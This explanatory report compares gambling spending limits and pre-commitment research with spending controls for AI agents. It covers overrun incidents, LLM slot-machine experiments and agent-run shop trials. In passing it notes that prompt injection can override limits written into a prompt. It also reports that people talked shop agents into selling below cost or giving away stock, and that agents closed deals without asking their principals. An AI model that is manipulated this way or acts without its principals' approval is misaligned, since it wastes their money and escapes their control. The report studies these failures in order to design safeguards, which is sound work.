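# Spending limits for AI agents: what gambling harm-minimisation rules can teach

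## How gambling limits and agent spending limits work

A spending limit caps how much someone can spend in a given period or on a given activity. Many countries require gambling operators to offer such limits, and some require every gambler to have one. More recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or company, have begun to spend their owners' money while doing so. Owners control that spending in much the same way, with ceilings, warnings, and pauses while a human decides.

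### Gambling harm and the case for deciding early

Researchers do not agree on a definition of gambling harm. *Understanding gambling related harm* (Langham, Thorne and colleagues, 2016) bases its definition on interviews, focus groups and posts on support forums. It includes any bad consequence that gambling causes or worsens, if it lowers the health or wellbeing of a person, family, community or population. The definition is deliberately broad, so it covers a partner who cannot pay the rent because of the gambling, and a gambler with no disorder who overspends badly once.

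According to the WHO's fact sheet *Gambling* (2024), 1.2% of the world's adults have a gambling disorder. Far more have milder problems. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) estimates that some 450 million adults at least occasionally have a symptom or a bad consequence from gambling. Low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers together bear about 85% of the total burden of harm in one Australian estimate, reported in the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Pre-commitment systems for electronic gambling machines*.

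Harm minimisation means trying to reduce the harm gambling causes. Some measures, such as shorter opening hours, cut supply, while others, such as teaching people the real odds, cut demand. Harris and Griffiths (2016), in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, distinguish both from harm reduction, which leaves gambling available and tries to make the time people spend on it safer. Spending limits are a harm-reduction measure.

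These limits are based on pre-commitment, which means deciding on a limit before spending starts so that it holds later. The usual illustration is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. For gambling machines, Thomas, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Review of electronic gaming machine pre-commitment features*, explain the reasoning in terms of "cold" and "hot" thinking. At home, a person can weigh a night's losses against the rent. In the venue, the lights, the sounds and the excitement of the game interfere with that judgement, and people tend to underestimate beforehand how strong the urge to gamble will be. Mistaken beliefs also encourage people to keep playing. A gambler may think that a win is due after a run of losses, or that playing on is the only way to recover the money. Some people gamble to escape their worries and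 lose track of how much they are spending.

The later decision is therefore worse than the earlier one, and in a predictable direction. The argument for limits depends on this, because if people judged equally well while gambling and beforehand, a limit would only get in their way. Thomas and colleagues cite Australian survey data suggesting that they do not. Around 70% of machine gamblers reported sometimes going over their own spending limits, and 12% did so often or always. Gamblers' own precautions are also weak. The Australian Institute of Family Studies notes that people leave their bank cards at home and then go back for more money, sometimes repeatedly.

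Even in theory, pre-commitment does not guarantee a sensible limit. Someone who already gambles heavily can calmly set a limit so high that it never takes effect.

### Kinds of limit

A deposit limit caps how much a person can pay into a gambling account. The limit can be gross, which ignores withdrawals, or net, which subtracts them from deposits. A loss limit caps stakes minus winnings over a period.

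The designer of a scheme must also decide whether limits are optional or compulsory. An optional limit, which much of the literature calls "voluntary", is one that a person may decline to set. A compulsory limit is one that everyone must have, whether they choose its size or a regulator fixes it. Compulsory limits are usually called "mandatory", which causes confusion. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, advised against the term because gamblers in nearly all "mandatory" systems still choose the amount themselves.

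A binding limit stops further spending when a person reaches it, but many limits are not binding. In 2015 the Australian state of Victoria introduced a scheme called YourPlay for its gambling machines. When players reached their limit, the machine froze briefly and displayed a message, which they could click through to keep gambling. The YourPlay card was also optional, so its limit didn't count money gambled without the card.

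Whether gamblers must set a limit is separate from whether the limit binds them once set. In 2010, for example, the Productivity Commission recommended a system in which every machine gambler would have to register but could decline to set a limit. Those who did set one could not revoke it within its period. A binding limit also needs a rule about changes, or gamblers could lift it on impulse. The rule is commonly a cooling-off period, a compulsory wait before a request to raise the limit takes effect. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the European countries with rules on such changes, decreases apply at once or nearly so, while increases take from 24 hours to seven days.

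Their review covers online gambling law in 30 European countries as it stood in autumn 2024. Twenty-seven had some legal provision for limits, but only eleven made any compulsory. In most countries each operator runs its own scheme, so a player who reaches the limit on one site can open an account on another. This movement of spending to another account, product or seller is called displacement. Only Germany had a scheme that covered competing operators, with a central file that records each player's deposit limit. Finland and Norway also covered their whole legal online markets, but through state monopolies.

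### Whose job is it to stop?

People who study gambling disagree, sometimes bitterly, about who should set the limits. One side holds that informed adults should decide for themselves whether to use a limit. The best-known statement of this view is the Reno Model, a framework that Alex Blaszczynski and two colleagues published in 2004. It treats gambling as legal entertainment and leaves the final decision to gamble with the individual, who needs accurate information to make it well. Under the model, programmes should mainly target people at high risk and avoid spoiling everyone else's enjoyment.

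Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, object that the model suited governments and operators because it required so little of them. They point out that the researchers who developed it prepared a follow-up paper for the Australian Gaming Council, an industry body. Hancock and Smith accept that gamblers are responsible for what they do, but argue that there are problem machines, venues and business practices as well as problem gamblers, so operators should owe their customers a duty of care.

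Wardle and colleagues treat gambling as a public-health matter, like alcohol. They want measures that reach the whole population, including enforceable deposit limits and universal pre-commitment. They think self-regulation works only where a company's interests match the public's. In gambling the two conflict, because a control that reduces harm also reduces profit. According to the WHO's fact sheet, people who gamble at harmful levels account for around 60% of losses, which are operators' revenue.

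Defenders of the Reno Model reply that critics have misread it, because it always made governments responsible for setting rules and operators responsible for carrying them out, with no one bearing the whole burden. That may be an accurate reading of the model, but it does not settle what the rules should be. No trial will resolve the part of this disagreement that is about freedom. The rest is about facts, above all whether the people who most need a limit will set one if limits are optional.

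### What AI agents spend money on

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes an AI agent as a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. One example is a system that tracks the level in a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges a refill. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The person or organisation whose money the agent spends is its principal. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task.

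Agents cost their principals money in two ways. Usage charges cover the running of the agent, including every call to the language model and the computing time for whatever the agent does. They usually accumulate on a meter and are billed later, and nobody chooses them one at a time. Purchases are payments to third parties for goods or services, such as the propane. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, for example, places orders on other companies' websites on the customer's behalf, and Visa and Mastercard are testing purchases by agents.

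The line between purchases and usage charges is blurred. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs a service that lets agents pay for data, web content and other agents' work during a task. According to TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*, the agent requests a resource, the seller's server replies with a standard "Payment Required" code, and the AWS software handles the payment in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to an ordinary currency. AWS says the service makes payments of less than a cent worthwhile. Each payment is formally a purchase, but in practice these payments behave more like usage charges because they are tiny and frequent and no human reviews them individually.

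It is hard to say how much money agents already spend. In April 2026 Davidovic and Tourpe called adoption in payments "early and still limited", with most existing systems helping people to find and compare products rather than paying for them. AWS's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* reports that a single service, which vets sellers before an agent pays them, has handled more than 20 million transactions started by agents. That count doesn't show how much money changed hands. At a cent each, 20million payments would total only $200,000, so the market could still be very small despite the many transactions.

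### Caps, triggers and approvals

One of the three main controls available to principals is a cap, a binding limit on how much an agent can spend in a given period or on a given task. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* shows how one works. The developer opens a "payment session" with a maximum amount and an expiry time. Before each payment, the service compares the request with the remaining budget and refuses it if it would go over. If a payment fails after the service has deducted the money, the service puts it back.

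A trigger is a condition, such as unusually fast spending or a payee the agent has never paid before, that causes a warning, a pause or a referral to a human. For example, AWS suggests alarms based on the speed of spending. An approval is a human decision required before a purchase or an increase in a limit. Davidovic and Tourpe report that humans typically still review and finalise the purchases agents propose, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake and what legally counts as an authorised payment.

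Gambling has rough counterparts to caps, triggers and approvals. A binding loss limit works like a cap, and a message that pops up after a long session works like a trigger. In Germany, a player needs the gambling authority's permission to deposit more than €1,000 a month, which is a form of approval.

### Four places to put a limit

The same number, say $50 a day, can sit in four different places, and it matters a good deal which one the principal picks.

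A spending limit can be set in the account that the money comes from. Under the AWS payment service, the owner puts money into a digital wallet through the wallet company's own website, which the agent cannot access. The agent can then spend no more than the wallet holds, provided the owner has not arranged automatic top-ups. For usage charges, the corresponding account is the one with the cloud or model provider.

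A limit can also be built into the payment credential, meaning the card, token or signed permission that the agent pays with. The Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard, uses digitally signed mandates that state who may spend, how much and under what conditions. A payment outside those terms fails the check, whatever the agent's reasons. The limit covers only payments made with that credential, so if the agent has a second card, that card may have a separate limit or none.

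The third place is the software around the agent. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes a gateway that all the agent's calls to language models, tools and other agents pass through. The gateway can therefore count usage charges as well as purchases. However, an agent that holds its own key to a paid service can bypass the gateway, which then doesn't count that spending.

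The last place to set a limit is in the agent's instructions, the written directions given to the model. Writing "spend no more than $50" there takes a few seconds and can help, because an agent given a budget can look for a cheaper supplier instead of reaching a cap halfway through the job. But a limit that exists only in the instructions is not binding. A language model samples its output from probabilities over possible next pieces of text, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. The instruction makes the agent more likely to stop at $50 but does not block a payment that would bring the total to $51.

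Other text can also override a spending limit written in a prompt. An agent reads web pages and tool outputs, where an attacker can plant commands, a technique called prompt injection. Ordinary errors can also lead to overspending. AWS mentions a model that misreads a response as permission to spend, and a payment that goes through twice because of an unexpected retry. Overspending may not be visible in any single step, because every request can be legitimate while the total is too high, and an instruction in a prompt doesn't keep a running total.

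AWS has a commercial interest in making this case because it sells the alternative. Davidovic and Tourpe, who have no product to sell, approach the problem from the payment system and reach much the same design, in which the model plans and proposes while fixed rules outside it determine whether money moves. A loose parallel in gambling is the posters beside machines advising people to set a limit and stick to it, which the Australian Institute of Family Studies lists among the measures that lack evidence or have proved largely ineffective.

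Moving the limit out of the agent's instructions is not enough if the agent can still raise it. The AWS service deals with this by using separate roles to set budgets and make payments, and neither role can do both.

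## How AI agents overspend, and where the comparison with gamblers holds

The largest collection of cases of AI agents overspending concerns usage charges. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued 63 confirmed incidents in which agents ran up costs their users had not intended.

### The 63 overruns

Khan searched 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and anyone can report a fault. Each project had stars from at least 1,000 users and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. Khan used search terms like "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", examined 167 candidate reports from 2023 to early 2026, and kept 110. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun. In most of the other 47, maintainers admitted that their software had no working cap, or users asked for one.

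The most common mechanism, found in 27 of the 110 reports, is the retry loop. An agent calls a tool, gets an error and keeps trying because nothing stops it, and each attempt costs money. In 22 reports, users could not properly see what they were spending. In another 13, the text sent with each request kept growing. Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text roughly the length of a short word, and an agent usually resends its history with every call, so a late step can cost far more than an early one. In one of these cases, a component meant to observe the agent sent up to two million tokens in a single call. Twelve reports concern software whose overall budget feature was missing or didn't work, and eleven concern agents that hand work to sub-agents.

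These counts are rough. A second person sorted the reports independently, and the two sorters agreed well on the type of report, such as a fixed bug or a feature request (Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less on the mechanism (0.44), partly because a retry loop inside a sub-agent belongs in two groups.

The sums are modest. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the feature that condenses long conversations. That is roughly $2.45 an hour, slow enough that anyone watching the spending could have stopped it. The most severe case cost about $2,150 and accounts for much of the catalogue's total.

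None of this shows how often agents overspend. Khan acknowledges picking projects partly because people had complained about costs there. The sample also leaves out closed commercial products and anything that companies recorded only on private systems, which may well include the largest losses. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found candidate cases in 12 of them, though only one person coded those. The problem is therefore probably common across projects, but the check gives no rate per user or per task. Khan also found no case in which something prevented an overrun before any user had paid, but a search for overruns would be unlikely to find one.

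### One budget, three sub-agents

Khan reproduced the sub-agent failure in a laboratory experiment. An agent has a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and starts three sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent is about to call a language model. The software estimates that a call will cost 31 units, but the actual cost is 23.

The first sub-agent checks the shared budget. The record shows zero and 31 is less than 60, so it sends its request. While it waits for the reply, the second sub-agent makes the same check. The record still shows zero because the first call hasn't finished, so the second sub-agent sends its request too, and then the third does the same. When the replies come back, each sub-agent records 23 units, for a total of 69.

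This happened in all 30 trials. If the sub-agents had taken turns, the record would have shown 46 units after two calls. The third estimate would have raised it to 77, above the cap of 60, so the check would have blocked the third call. The check was correct, but the gap between checking the budget and recording the expense allowed the overspend. The possible overspend grows with the number of sub-agents. A hundred starting together could spend 2,300 units under the same cap.

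The remedy is to reserve the money at the same moment as the budget check. When Khan did this, the first sub-agent reserved 31 units. A second reservation would have brought the total to 62, so the software refused the other two sub-agents. The sub-agents never overspent in 30 trials, although only one in each trial did any work. Dividing the budget among the sub-agents beforehand also prevents the overrun.

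### Language models at a losing slot machine

Faults like these are bookkeeping failures that even a sensible agent could have, and they don't look much like gambling. Some researchers have let language models gamble to test whether they also make gamblers' mistakes.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play a slot machine, starting each game with $100. A spin won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was ten cents per dollar bet (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10). The model could stop at any point, and the best move was to stop before the first spin. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. The prompt had 32 versions, which differed in whether they included extra lines such as an instruction to set a target.

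| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with self-chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Some of that gap arises because a $100 bet, unlike a $10 bet, can end the game in one spin. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a version with the same maximum bet in both conditions. The model always staked the maximum in one condition and could stake any amount up to it in the other. Averaged over three commercial models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher with free choice, depending on the maximum. However, these prompts contained all five of the extra lines. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt.

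The models showed signs of loss-chasing, which means betting more to win back losses, but the headline numbers make these signs look clearer than they are. After a single loss, models that chose their own bets raised the share of their balance at stake by 58% on average. With fixed bets the share rose by 10%, purely because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. The same effect must account for some of the 58%, and the measure inflates that figure further by counting every decrease as zero. The models also raised the share by 28% after a win, so it's hard to say how much of the increase after a loss was an attempt to recover the money.

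One follow-up, run only on the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B, comes close to a test of pre-commitment. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers fixed the stake at $70, and in 5% when it chose its own stake once, at the start, up to $70. When it could choose a new stake every round, with the same maximum, it went bankrupt in 85%. Its bets in that last condition averaged $31, compared with $68 under the fixed stake, but it played about 16 rounds instead of one or two and always bet again after its first loss.

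The theory behind pre-commitment predicts this pattern, in which decisions made during play cause the harm. But the model had committed to a bet size, not a maximum loss, so it could have kept betting that amount, and it mostly stopped instead. Perhaps a player who can always drop to a smaller bet finds it easier to justify one more round. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one weak model.

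In a second task, with a menu of losing investments, telling the models to set their own target for winnings nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their target during play in roughly 25% to 37% of those games, counting only targets they stated outright. A target for winnings isn't the same as a loss limit, but these results are still a reason not to let an agent write its own stopping rule.

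### Disposition or imitation?

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that a model craves anything. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people trying to win their money back, and a prompt set in a casino may lead a model to produce similar text.

The researchers tested a narrow version of this idea by adding a sample game to the prompt, with either a cautious or an escalating player. Of six pairings of a commercial model with a betting rule, only Gemini with free bets changed clearly, going from 21% bankruptcy to 52%. The sample games also contained an accounting error that made escalation look more profitable than it was. So the models were not, in general, copying the example in the prompt. The test can't show whether they were imitating what they had read in training. Altering the internal activations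 of two open models changed the size of their bets, but this doesn't settle the question, since it could happen whether or not the models were imitating their training data.

The models' explanations for their bets are also weak evidence. The models often wrote that they needed to recover losses. But *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1 on a similar slot machine, cites earlier research in which models gave confident explanations that may not match how they reached their answers.

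AI models seem unlikely to have a stable taste for risk, because instructions can greatly change how much risk they take. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which players race to develop a technology and can cut corners on safety. Telling a model to adopt the most risk-loving of six personas, instead of the most cautious, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the slot-machine study, when models were told that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, bankruptcy with free bets fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA.

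For someone setting a limit, how easily the behaviour changes matters more than where it comes from. An agent that spends carefully under one prompt may spend recklessly under another, and a working agent's prompt includes any web pages and messages it reads. A principal therefore can't test an agent once and rely on its restraint afterwards. An instruction also falls far short of a binding limit. Even with the reduction for LLaMA, nearly half of those games still ended in ruin.

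All six models were small, cheap ones and are now old. There seems to be no published rerun of the slot machine experiment on models from 2026. Newer models aren't necessarily more cautious, though. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and found that the more advanced ones gambled more often when the alternative was a certain loss.

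The closest evidence on newer models is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which had models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 bet through a season of English Premier League football at real bookmakers' odds. Every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost the least, at 8%. Several models went broke in some runs, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit.

This was a test of skill, and the models had to place at least one bet on every matchday. With a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, a small loss is what most people would have managed. Going broke is harder to excuse, because penny bets were allowed. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake:

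$$f^* = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

Here *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per dollar staked. A bet at even odds with a 55% chance of winning justifies staking 10%. For the slot machine, where *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 2, the formula gives −5%, so the bettor should not bet. A bettor who overestimates *p* stakes too much every time, and Grady and colleagues found that the models allowed poorly for errors in their own estimates. Misjudging the odds is enough to explain this overstaking, without any compulsion.

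### Agents that run shops

Losses look different again in business trials, where agents spend money on purchases. The best-known trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the first version's instructions, which warned the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and advised against excessively large orders. The agent still lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

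Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although people could still manipulate the agent. By June 2026 Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better, but he co-founded Andon Labs, the company that installed the shop, so he is not a neutral judge. Agents elsewhere were doing worse. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded one to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

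Andon Labs also gave an agent based on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month the agent had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was normal for opening a café, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, the agent no longer had a record of it.

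In the most recent trial, Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before computing costs. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the smallest average loss, $89, although it sold nothing and turned away paying customers. Doing nothing is the right choice at a slot machine, but an agent that does nothing in a business usually isn't doing its job, so low spending is a poor measure of whether an agent handles money well.

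A spending cap would have done little to prevent most of these losses. The $1,000 in each business account was already a cap in effect, and the average losses were far below it. The gloves were an ordinary purchase apart from the quantity. An agent that sells a cube below cost or gives away a games console makes no payment, so a cap on payments wouldn't apply. A gambling loss limit, which sets winnings against stakes, is closer to what the owner of a shop run by an agent needs.

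Small mistakes can also go unnoticed. In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, quotes the agent as saying it had put them in the cart Smith checked out. If so, Smith had the final say and missed them. Some trials omit that final check. In a marketplace that Anthropic set up on its internal chat system, agents haggled over people's real belongings and closed the deals without asking the people they represented.

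### What the comparison gets right

Lee and colleagues use the comparison with gambling to diagnose models, measuring them against the clinical signs of pathological gambling. For real agents, they recommend monitoring. Whether gamblers' limits would suit agents is a separate question.

The comparison works well for how losses build up. An evening at a gambling machine and an agent's retry loop both consist of many small payments, and people misjudge the total. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, expect users to underestimate the accumulating cost of agents, and mention one student who accidentally used up a whole course's budget. A limit on the running total addresses this in both settings, even if nobody can identify which payment was the mistake.

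In both settings, there are also people who gain when the spending continues. A casino designs its games to keep customers playing. The employees who wanted cheap tungsten had no such games, but they also found that persistence worked. In both cases, it helps to set the limit before the persuasion starts and to make sure the gambler or agent can't change it.

### Where agents differ

Gamblers set limits on themselves, but an agent's principal sets its limit for it. This makes limits much easier to apply to agents. The principal doesn't need the agent's consent, so there is no risk that the agents that most need limits won't choose them. The argument about freedom that divides gambling researchers doesn't arise either, since hardly anyone would defend an agent's right to overspend its owner's money. The principal is still human, however, and someone whose agent has used 95% of its budget on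 a nearly finished job is in a poor position to judge whether the job deserves another $200. The gambling evidence on raising limits may therefore be more useful for principals than for agents.

The argument for pre-commitment also assumes a person who is calm at some times and excited at others, but an agent may not have either state. A day's wait can weaken a gambler's urge to continue, whereas a language model given the same text a day later will produce the same range of answers. A cooling-off period on an agent's own requests is therefore pointless unless somebody uses the time to review the request or change what the model reads. However, a principal can restart an agent with no memory of its losses, which no gambling regulator can do with a gambler.

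An agent can make many payments before its principal has read the first warning, so any control that relies on a human noticing is weaker than it would be in a casino. Speed doesn't weaken a cap that software checks before each payment. Khan's version of this check adds less than 200 billionths of a second.

Copying is a more serious problem. A gambler who wants to get round a limit has to open another account or go to another venue. An agent can start ten sub-agents as a normal part of its work, without meaning to evade a limit. In the laboratory case above, three sub-agents broke a cap that each had checked.

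An agent may also treat its cap as a target, much as some gamblers' spending bunches just below a threshold. When Lee and colleagues raised the maximum slot-machine bet from $10 to $70, GPT-4o-mini's average bet rose from about $7 to $21, and Gemini's from about $10 to $48. This is only slight evidence that the models treated the maximum as a target, because a higher maximum also permits larger bets. Still, a generous cap set "just in case" may increase spending. A principal could enforce the cap without telling the agent, which is hardly an option with a gambler, but then the agent can't plan its work to fit the money available.

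When an AI agent overspends, someone else bears the loss. Gambling losses hurt families too, but the gambler also feels them, which restrains many people somewhat. An agent has nothing of its own to lose, so its principal shouldn't count on it to slow down as the money runs out. But the person who pays usually also sets the cap, and so has good reason to want one that works. Gambling operators have the opposite incentive. Companies that sell model usage by the token are in between, since they earn from overruns but also want customers to come back.

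Stopping an agent partway through a job can waste the money already spent. An agent that reaches its limit halfway through building an app may leave nothing usable, whereas a gambler who reaches a limit keeps whatever money is left and loses, at most, some enjoyment. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report complaints from users that a large part of their usage goes on responses that break off unfinished. This makes a cap harder to set, because the right amount depends on what the finished job is worth.

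Agents are far easier to experiment on than gamblers. To learn how a loss limit affects gamblers, researchers have to recruit people or wait for a law to change, and the participants can lose real money. A principal can run the same agent a hundred times against a proposed cap, with simulated payments, before giving it a payment card. The results will go out of date sooner than results for people, since an agent may behave quite differently with a new model or a reworded prompt, but the test is easy to repeat.

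## Optional limits: what happens when people may set their own

Most European countries that provide for gambling limits let gamblers decline them. The most direct test of whether offering an optional limit reduces losses took place on the website of Paf, a publicly governed gambling company from Finland's Åland Islands. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 new customers, all mainly online slot machine players, for 90 days after they registered.

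### The Åland trial

When someone began to register, Paf's software randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups saw a prompt asking how much they wanted to spend, with a box for a weekly deposit limit and an easy way to skip the question. These three groups differed only in when the prompt appeared. The fourth group saw no prompt but could find the same limits under a tab called "Safe gaming tools".

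| When the site asked | Customers | Set a limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it | Customers who lost money overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,065 | 6.5% | 40.6% | 79.2% |
| At registration | 1,098 | 45.0% | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Just before the first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% | 29.2% | 80.5% |
| Just after the first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% | 39.0% | 77.5% |

When the gambling site asked people at registration to set a limit, about seven times as many did so as when it never asked. But the prompts made no detectable difference to how many customers lost money, how much they lost, how much they deposited in total, or how many days they gambled.

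A small benefit is still possible. Among customers who lost money, the prompted groups lost about 8% less than the unprompted group (converted from the paper's logarithmic scale), with a 95% confidence interval from 20% less to 7% more. For the most active tenth of players, whose typical losses were roughly ten times as large, the interval runs from 30% less to 56% more, which is too wide to conclude much about the people a limit is mainly meant to protect.

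One reason so many extra limits achieved so little is that many customers hardly gambled. A quarter never came back after their first day, and half gambled on three days or fewer. Customers also chose their own limits, with no maximum. The median weekly limit in the group prompted at registration was €50, but one limit in 20 was €500 or more.

Limits were also easy to undo. When a limit blocked a deposit, the message included a link for changing the limit, and a higher one took effect after seven days. About a third of the customers who set a limit after being prompted later raised or removed it. These customers lost roughly two to two and a half times as much as those who never set a limit, so the people losing most tended to be the ones who loosened their limits.

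Between 47% and 61% of limit-setters in the prompted groups reached their limit at least once, so many of the limits did block deposits, at least for a while. Perhaps these people waited until the next week and then made the same deposits. Gambling on other sites doesn't explain the result. Ivanova and colleagues counted only losses at Paf, so any money that moved elsewhere would have made the prompts look more effective than they were.

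The trial tested a single prompt and did not test limits themselves. Ivanova and colleagues point out that testing whether a limit itself reduces losses would require giving some people a compulsory limit of a certain size.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

With the same data, a simpler study that only compared customers who set a limit and kept it with customers who set none could easily have gone wrong, because the result depends on the group. In the unprompted group, customers who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none, which might suggest that limits make people lose more. In the group prompted at registration, they lost about a third less than those who set none, which would suggest that limits work rather well.

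Neither difference measures the limit's effect, because the limit was the same in both groups but different people chose it. The few who looked for a limit without a prompt were probably those who already had trouble controlling their spending. When people were prompted, many cautious people set one too, and those who found it too tight raised it, which removed them from the comparison.

Most of the favourable evidence on optional limits has trouble separating the effect of a limit from the effect of already wanting to gamble less. *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* reports that, among the heaviest players, those who had chosen a limit gambled significantly less a year later than those who had not. The limit may have caused the difference, but a heavy gambler who sets one has often just decided to cut down, and might have done so without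 it.

*Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021) compared 153 Australian bettors who set a limit with 153 who didn't. Losses fell more among those who set a limit, but only if they had previously lost low or moderate amounts. This is nearly the reverse of the finding about heavy players, although the comparison group had too few heavy bettors to rule out an effect among them. Heirene and Gainsbury conclude that gambling sites should encourage limits. Their evidence is consistent with that advice, but it can't show whether the limits reduced losses or whether people who chose to set one would have cut back anyway. They also had no data on whether the bettors moved to other sites.

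### Asking people who have already said no

The Åland customers were new. Other trials have tested ways to persuade existing customers to set a limit. Most of those customers had already passed up the chance to set one, and far fewer of them agreed.

The comparison of limit-setters above was a side analysis in a larger randomised trial. In October 2019, four Australian betting sites sent messages about deposit limits to 22,743 customers and sent none to 3,817 others. Within days, 161 of the customers who got a message had set a limit (0.71%), compared with three of those who didn't (0.08%). The relative effect was large, but more than 99% of those messaged had still not set a new limit. It made no clear difference whether the message described the tool, promoted its benefits or mentioned that other people found it useful.

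The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) describes a more ambitious attempt with bet365, a large British gambling company. The team, which applies behavioural science to public policy, wanted to know whether limits would work better with a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder to abandon a plan. These devices usually penalise people for giving up, for example with a fine, but the team couldn't use penalties here and relied on reminders.

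All 23,592 customers in the trial got invitations to set a deposit limit. A control group of 7,876 saw bet365's ordinary limit page. Another 7,855 were also asked to write down the advice they would give someone else setting a limit, and the remaining 7,861 were asked to pick a reason for setting their own. People who wrote advice or picked a reason got it back in text messages three, ten and 21 days after setting the limit.

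The extra steps discouraged people from setting a limit. In the control group 4.4% set one, compared with 3.6% of those asked for advice and 2.9% of those asked for a reason. Average deposits over the next 30 days were £266 in the control group. The team's estimates for the other two groups, £265 and £273, were statistically indistinguishable from that figure.

We can learn little from this result about the effect of limits, because fewer than one customer in 20 set one. Even if setting a limit had halved those customers' deposits, the group averages would have changed only slightly. Everyone in the trial was also invited to set a limit, so we can't tell whether inviting people is better than leaving them alone. The trial does show that a limit page should be short, because only 36 of the 282 people who set a limit in the advice group wrote anything when asked.

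A third trial, *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2022), began with a survey of more than 3,000 regular bettors to find the wording they thought most helpful. The researchers then recruited 1,249 bettors and texted some of them the preferred message for four weeks, either weekly or fortnightly, in a personalised or a standard version. A comparison group got no messages. Only 660 people completed the final survey.

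The message had no detectable effect on whether people set a deposit limit, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase or decrease. Of the people who had no deposit limit at the start, 18% reported setting one during the four weeks, whether or not they got messages. Hing and colleagues suspect that their opening survey, which asked detailed questions about people's betting and its harms, was a stronger prompt than any text message.

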